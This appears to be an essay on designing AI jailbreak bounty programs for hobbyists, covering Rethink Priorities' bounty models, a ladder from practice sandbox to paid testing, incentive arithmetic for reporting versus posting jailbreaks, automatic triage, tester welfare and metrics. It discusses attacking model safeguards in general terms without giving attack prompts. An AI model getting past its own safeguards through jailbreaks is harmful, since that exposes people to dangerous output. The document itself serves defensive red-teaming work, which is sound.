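Patrick Levermore's report for the think tank Rethink Priorities, written in the first half of 2023, sets out three kinds of AI safety bounty. The table gives its suggested terms.

| | Dangerous capabilities | Judged by a panel | Trusted testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | The public | The public | About 20 invited people |
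| What wins | Showing an ability that professional evaluators had missed | Convincing experts that a problem deserves attention | A broad range of findings |
| Access | The public version | The public version | Extra tools and information |
| Largest prize | $1 million | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected cost, excluding staff | $500,000 | $50,000 | $260,000 |
| Publication | Everything judged safe | After coordination | After coordination, or never |

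Rethink Priorities preferred the first kind of program, because precise criteria and large prizes should attract the most skilled people. It is a poor starting point for hobbyists, because few could win and an amateur testing whether a model can run a phishing campaign might send the emails to real people. Rethink Priorities was also unsure that bounties would remain worthwhile as models became more capable, and suggested reviewing the danger every year. Models have become far more capable since then, so inviting anyone to search for dangerous abilities looks riskier.

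The second model suits hobbyists better, but OpenAI had disappointing results with something similar. Its 2022 ChatGPT Feedback Contest drew 1,500 entries for 20 prizes of $500 in credits. One researcher told Rethink Priorities that none of the entries had taught OpenAI's researchers anything important. The researcher blamed the contest's setup and suggested asking each entrant for several examples of the same problem to show whether it was systematic.

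The third model resembles the biology bounties that OpenAI and Anthropic later ran. It gives testers the access they need but leaves out nearly everyone without a reputation. A program for hobbyists could use the second model to find testers and then move the best of them into the third.

### A ladder from play to paid work

The table sets out four steps. A hobbyist could stay on any of them indefinitely.

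| Step | Who may enter | What they may do | What ends participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Anyone, under any name | Attack surrogate goals on a practice model | Attacking other users or the developer's own systems, or repeatedly seeking dangerous help |
| Public reporting | Anyone who has jailbroken a released model | Test just enough to show that the jailbreak works, then report it | Using the output for harm, demanding money for silence, breaking the embargo or inventing reports |
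| Vetted access | Adults with a good record on the first two steps who pass an identity check | Attack real safeguards and see which layer blocked each attempt | Leaking prompts or dangerous answers, or sharing the access |
| Paid contract | Vetted testers whose work has been useful | Carry out assigned tests for an hourly fee | The end of the contract, or a serious breach |

The closest precedent for the sandbox is Anthropic's public demo of February 2025, which closed after a week and used real weapons questions. A sandbox with surrogate goals could stay open all year. It could also record every prompt and answer automatically, which would help hobbyists who don't keep orderly notes.

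*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes using a similar test environment to admit people with no track record to private bounties. Applicants would explain their strategy as they went, and a language model might grade them to save staff time. The essay proposes that they sign an NDA first, but with beekeeping as the target, an embargo on methods that transfer to other targets should be enough.

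A developer could borrow rules for the reporting channel from Anthropic's ordinary security bounty. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, keep the reporter's name private and give public credit to anyone who wants it. It pays only the first person to report a flaw, and pays once for several flaws with the same cause. A hobbyist who is second to report a jailbreak has still shown skill, so the hobbyist program could pay the first finder and count the second report toward vetted access.

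Someone could qualify for vetted access by clearing the hardest sandbox level or by sending, say, three valid reports. The NDA at this step would cover only prompts and dangerous answers. There is precedent for the upper half of the ladder, since Gray Swan already has a path from public contests to private paid testing.

A tester who breaks a rule should normally drop one level in the program but keep their ordinary account. Publishing two days early is a nuisance, but the developer would probably still want to hear about that tester's next jailbreak. If a tester uses a jailbreak to attack a clinic, they should immediately lose both their place in the program and their ordinary account.

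### Reporting or posting

Whether anyone climbs the ladder depends on how reporting a jailbreak compares with posting it on X. The following example uses invented numbers to put a dollar value on everything a hobbyist might care about.

A hobbyist has found a moderately harmful jailbreak. Posting it today would bring attention that she values at $600, but also a 10% chance that the developer would ban her account, which she values at $500. That risk costs her $50, so posting is worth $550 to her.

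The developer offers a $1,000 bounty but accepts only 20% of reports like hers. If it accepts hers, it will also credit her on its website, which she values at $200. Writing the report takes effort worth $40. Reporting is worth 0.2 × ($1,000 + $200) − $40 = $200, so she posts. The table shows what happens if the developer changes one term at a time.

| Terms | Value of reporting | Value of posting | Average bounty paid per report |
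|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $200 | $550 | $200 |
| Bounty doubled to $2,000 | $400 | $550 | $400 |
| Acceptance raised to 60% | $680 | $550 | $600 |
| Permission to publish after the embargo | $600 | $550 | $200 |

Doubling the bounty doesn't change her decision because she has only a one-in-five chance of getting it. Each extra dollar is worth 20 cents to her, so the bounty would have to exceed $2,750 before she reported. Permission to publish does change her decision, because she gets it whether or not the developer accepts her report. In the example, the attention from publishing later is worth $400 to her, less than immediate attention, because the jailbreak will probably no longer work by then. Permission to publish is also the cheapest change for the developer.

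The order would change if a program already accepted most reports. At 80% acceptance, doubling the bounty would add $800 to the value of reporting, while making acceptance certain would add only $240. Larger bounties therefore make the most sense once hobbyists trust the program to pay.

The threat of a ban does little to deter the hobbyist in this example. Under the original terms, the developer would have to ban more than 80% of the people who posted jailbreaks before the hobbyist would prefer to report hers. A hobbyist who depends on her account for work would be easier to deter, and one who enjoys the notoriety of a ban would be harder.

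A developer can raise the acceptance rate without lowering its standards by helping people avoid sending reports it will reject. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* recommends publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports, with the reasons for each decision. According to the essay, OpenAI's public safety bounty had rewarded only six reports, with a recent average payment of $250, and gave no information about the reports it had rejected. A hobbyist can't tell from that record how likely a report is to be accepted.

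Another remedy, which Adam Gleave of FAR.AI suggested to Rethink Priorities, is for testers to first describe the kind of problem they expect to demonstrate and for the organizer to then name a price for it. Testers might still fail to find a jailbreak, but they would no longer spend weeks on one only to learn that the developer didn't want it.

### The cost of reading reports

An open channel will attract many bad reports, especially now that AI can write them, so the developer should test reported prompts automatically before a person reads anything. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 reports arrive in a month, 20 of them are valid, and a person needs half an hour to check each one. If running every prompt 20 times removed 85% of the invalid reports and one of the valid ones, checking the rest would take 83 hours instead of 500.

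| | People read everything | People read what passes the automatic test |
|---|---|---|
| Reports read | 1,000 | 166 |
| Valid reports found | 20 | 19 |
| Reviewing time | 500 hours | 83 hours |
| Time per valid report | 25 hours | about 4.4 hours |

The lost report could matter a lot if it was the only one about biological weapons. A jailbreak that works one time in ten has a 12% chance of failing all 20 runs (0.9²⁰), but less than a 1% chance of failing 50. Extra runs take little compute, so the developer could do more of them for the most dangerous subjects. It could also have a person read every report that claims to involve mass harm. It should not require jailbreaks to work reliably, since a terrorist can retry one many times and needs it to work only once.

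After the automatic test, staff could rank the remaining reports with Anthropic's draft severity scale or a similar one. A reply such as "we reproduced this and rate it low" takes little time to write, and slow or missing replies are among bug hunters' biggest complaints.

### Payment and enjoyment

Many hobbyists jailbreak models for fun, and paying them could make it feel like a job. Psychologists call this crowding out. The idea owes much to three small experiments that Edward Deci published in 1971, which *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes in detail.

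In the first, 24 students worked on spatial puzzles in three sessions. During an eight-minute break in the first and last sessions, Deci secretly timed how long they kept playing when they could have read a magazine. In the second session, he paid half of them $1 for each puzzle they solved, then told them the money had run out. The paid students' playing time during the break fell more between the first and last sessions than the unpaid students' did.

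In the second experiment, one of two four-person teams at a college newspaper received 50 cents per headline for three weeks. After the payments stopped, the unpaid team kept getting faster at writing headlines, while the paid team hardly improved. The third experiment repeated the first with praise instead of money, and the praised students stayed interested.

The puzzle experiment was weak evidence. Its result was only marginally significant, the groups differed before anyone was paid, and students who played during a break may have thought they were still supposed to perform. Richard Ryan and colleagues doubt that a journal would publish the paper today, even though Ryan developed Deci's theory with him and has good reason to defend it.

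More convincing evidence comes from *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999), which combined 128 studies after the effect was dismissed as a myth in a rival 1996 analysis. Rewards for good performance reduced people's later voluntary effort by 0.28 standard deviations, and rewards for completing a task reduced it by 0.36. If effort follows a bell curve, the smaller reduction means about 61% of unrewarded people did more than the average rewarded person, compared with 50% if rewards made no difference. Praise increased voluntary effort by about as much as rewards reduced it.

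The concern is reasonable, because a bounty rewards completion or performance. But these experiments measured what people did after the rewards stopped, so they are weak evidence about a bounty that continues. Short campaigns would carry the most risk, since they could leave hobbyists less interested than they were at the start. Skilled adults may also react differently from students given puzzles. *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (2026) cites a study in which pay did not undermine the motivation of programmers working on Apache, free software for running websites, but also cites evidence that payment has reduced volunteers' effort elsewhere.

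The program would pay nothing in the sandbox, where hobbyists would get levels, quick feedback and praise. It would pay them only for reporting, when they do the dull work of writing up a finding. Akgul and colleagues found that bug hunters rank money and learning above everything else, so a program that paid nothing at all would probably lose many of the people who could be most useful to it.

### Pseudonyms and teenagers

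Identity checks would exclude pseudonymous jailbreakers like Pliny, and perhaps people whose employers would disapprove. The first two steps don't need them unless the developer pays someone, in which case it has to know enough about the person to obey tax and sanctions law. An intermediary such as HackerOne could check the person's identity and show the developer only a username. Jailbreakers who refused even that could take public credit instead of payment, or perhaps have the money sent to a charity.

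Testers who want vetted access would have to tell someone who they are, because the developer is showing them how its safeguards work. Some excellent jailbreakers will refuse, and the program would have to rely on what they report through the public channel.

Age is a harder problem. An adults-only program would have turned away the 17-year-old George Hotz. A sandbox about beekeeping could safely admit teenagers, and the developer could accept their reports about minor jailbreaks and, with a parent's consent, pay them. The developer should not invite a 15-year-old, however talented, to extract weapons instructions or sexual material. A teenager could build a record in the sandbox and apply for vetted access at 18.

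### Cheap labor

A developer could use enthusiastic amateurs to avoid paying professionals. OpenAI's feedback contest, for example, cost only about $7 in credits per entry. Rethink Priorities reports that fewer than 1% of registered HackerOne accounts had ever earned a cash prize. Most account holders may never have tried very hard, but many people are evidently willing to work without pay.

Defenders of bounties can answer that hobbyists were already doing this for free and may stop whenever they like. That argument is fair for someone playing in a sandbox in their spare time, but less convincing once the developer chooses the target, sets a deadline and expects a written report. A sensible rule would be to pay by the hour for any work the developer assigns and use prizes only for work people choose themselves.

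Developers also have a practical reason to keep their professional testers, since expert teams seem better than crowds at finding universal jailbreaks. Rethink Priorities recommends bounties as one of several layers, after internal testing and outside audits. Routine testing jobs are more vulnerable, though probably more to automated attackers than to hobbyists. A developer could reassure its staff by publishing its spending on paid testers next to its spending on prizes.

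### Disturbing output

Successful jailbreaks can produce descriptions of torture, child abuse or suicide, and a dedicated tester may read hundreds of them. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American content moderators who said their work had damaged their mental health. Those moderators spent whole shifts looking at images and videos of real violence, so the case doesn't show how often jailbreakers would be harmed. Jailbreakers also have the extra burden of thinking up the disturbing requests themselves.

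Surrogate goals protect testers best, because someone working on a harmless topic such as beekeeping doesn't have to read anything upsetting. On the higher steps, testers could choose their subjects in advance and refuse any of them without losing their place in the program. Automatic grading would also spare them from reading every answer to see whether an attack had worked. For contractors, the developer should limit the hours spent on disturbing material and pay for counseling. It would also have to protect the staff who review the reports. Some material, such as sexual images of children, should never be a target.

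Some hobbyists already seek out disturbing output on their own, and these measures would not reach them. A program could at least give them somebody to talk to and a less unpleasant way to show their skill.

### Training future abusers

A sandbox that teaches people to defeat safeguards might teach a few who later do harm. Alex Rice, HackerOne's co-founder and then its chief technology officer, told Rethink Priorities that people very rarely learn ethical hacking and then turn to crime. He also said that criminal groups run their own training, so defenders need a supply of skilled people too. His company profits from such programs, and he gave no figures, but Rethink Priorities found the argument plausible. Exceptions include the attacker in Anthropic's misuse report who claimed to have collected bounties from companies they had also extorted.

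Criminals already get past weak safeguards with a simple claim of permission, so a sandbox would teach them little about those. But breaking a well-defended model takes skill that is still scarce, and a good training program would spread that skill. The ladder limits this risk by withholding techniques that work on real safeguards and by giving detailed access only to people with a known identity and a record of reporting. For advanced biology, the developer would still need to check professional credentials, even for people with good sandbox scores.

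If 1,000 people train in the sandbox, 30 go on to report serious jailbreaks and one becomes a criminal, the program has probably made models safer, as long as the developer fixes what the 30 report. Otherwise, the program has trained a criminal without making models safer.

### Signs of success

The number of reports is a poor measure, because a flood of AI-written ones would look like a triumph. Five others would be more informative:

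- **Time to fix.** The developer would publish the median for each level of severity, counting from the first report and including jailbreaks it hasn't fixed yet. Otherwise it could improve the figure by ignoring the hardest ones.
- **Share reported first.** If 40 harmful jailbreaks appear in public in three months and their finders had privately reported ten of them beforehand, the share is 25%. An increase would suggest that hobbyists are changing their habits.
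- **Survival of fixes.** Staff would try to reword each jailbreak a month after the fix. A program that blocks 100 prompts and leaves 90 easy variations has achieved very little.
- **Progress up the ladder.** This is the number of people without credentials who entered through the sandbox and later sent a valid report. If it stays near zero, the program is entertaining hobbyists without recruiting them.
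- **Reviewing time per valid report.** If this keeps rising, the channel may not last.

Developers would find it harder to define time to fix in a flattering way if the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose published the figure. Calculating the share of jailbreaks reported to a developer before they become public also requires an outside count of public jailbreaks, since the developer might overlook some.

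Good figures would not prove that the program worked, because models are becoming harder to jailbreak anyway. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* recommends that developers study whether their bounties help, and says that they may make a negligible difference. To measure the program's effect, a developer with more qualified applicants for vetted access than places could choose among them by lottery, then compare what the winners and losers reported and posted over the next year.
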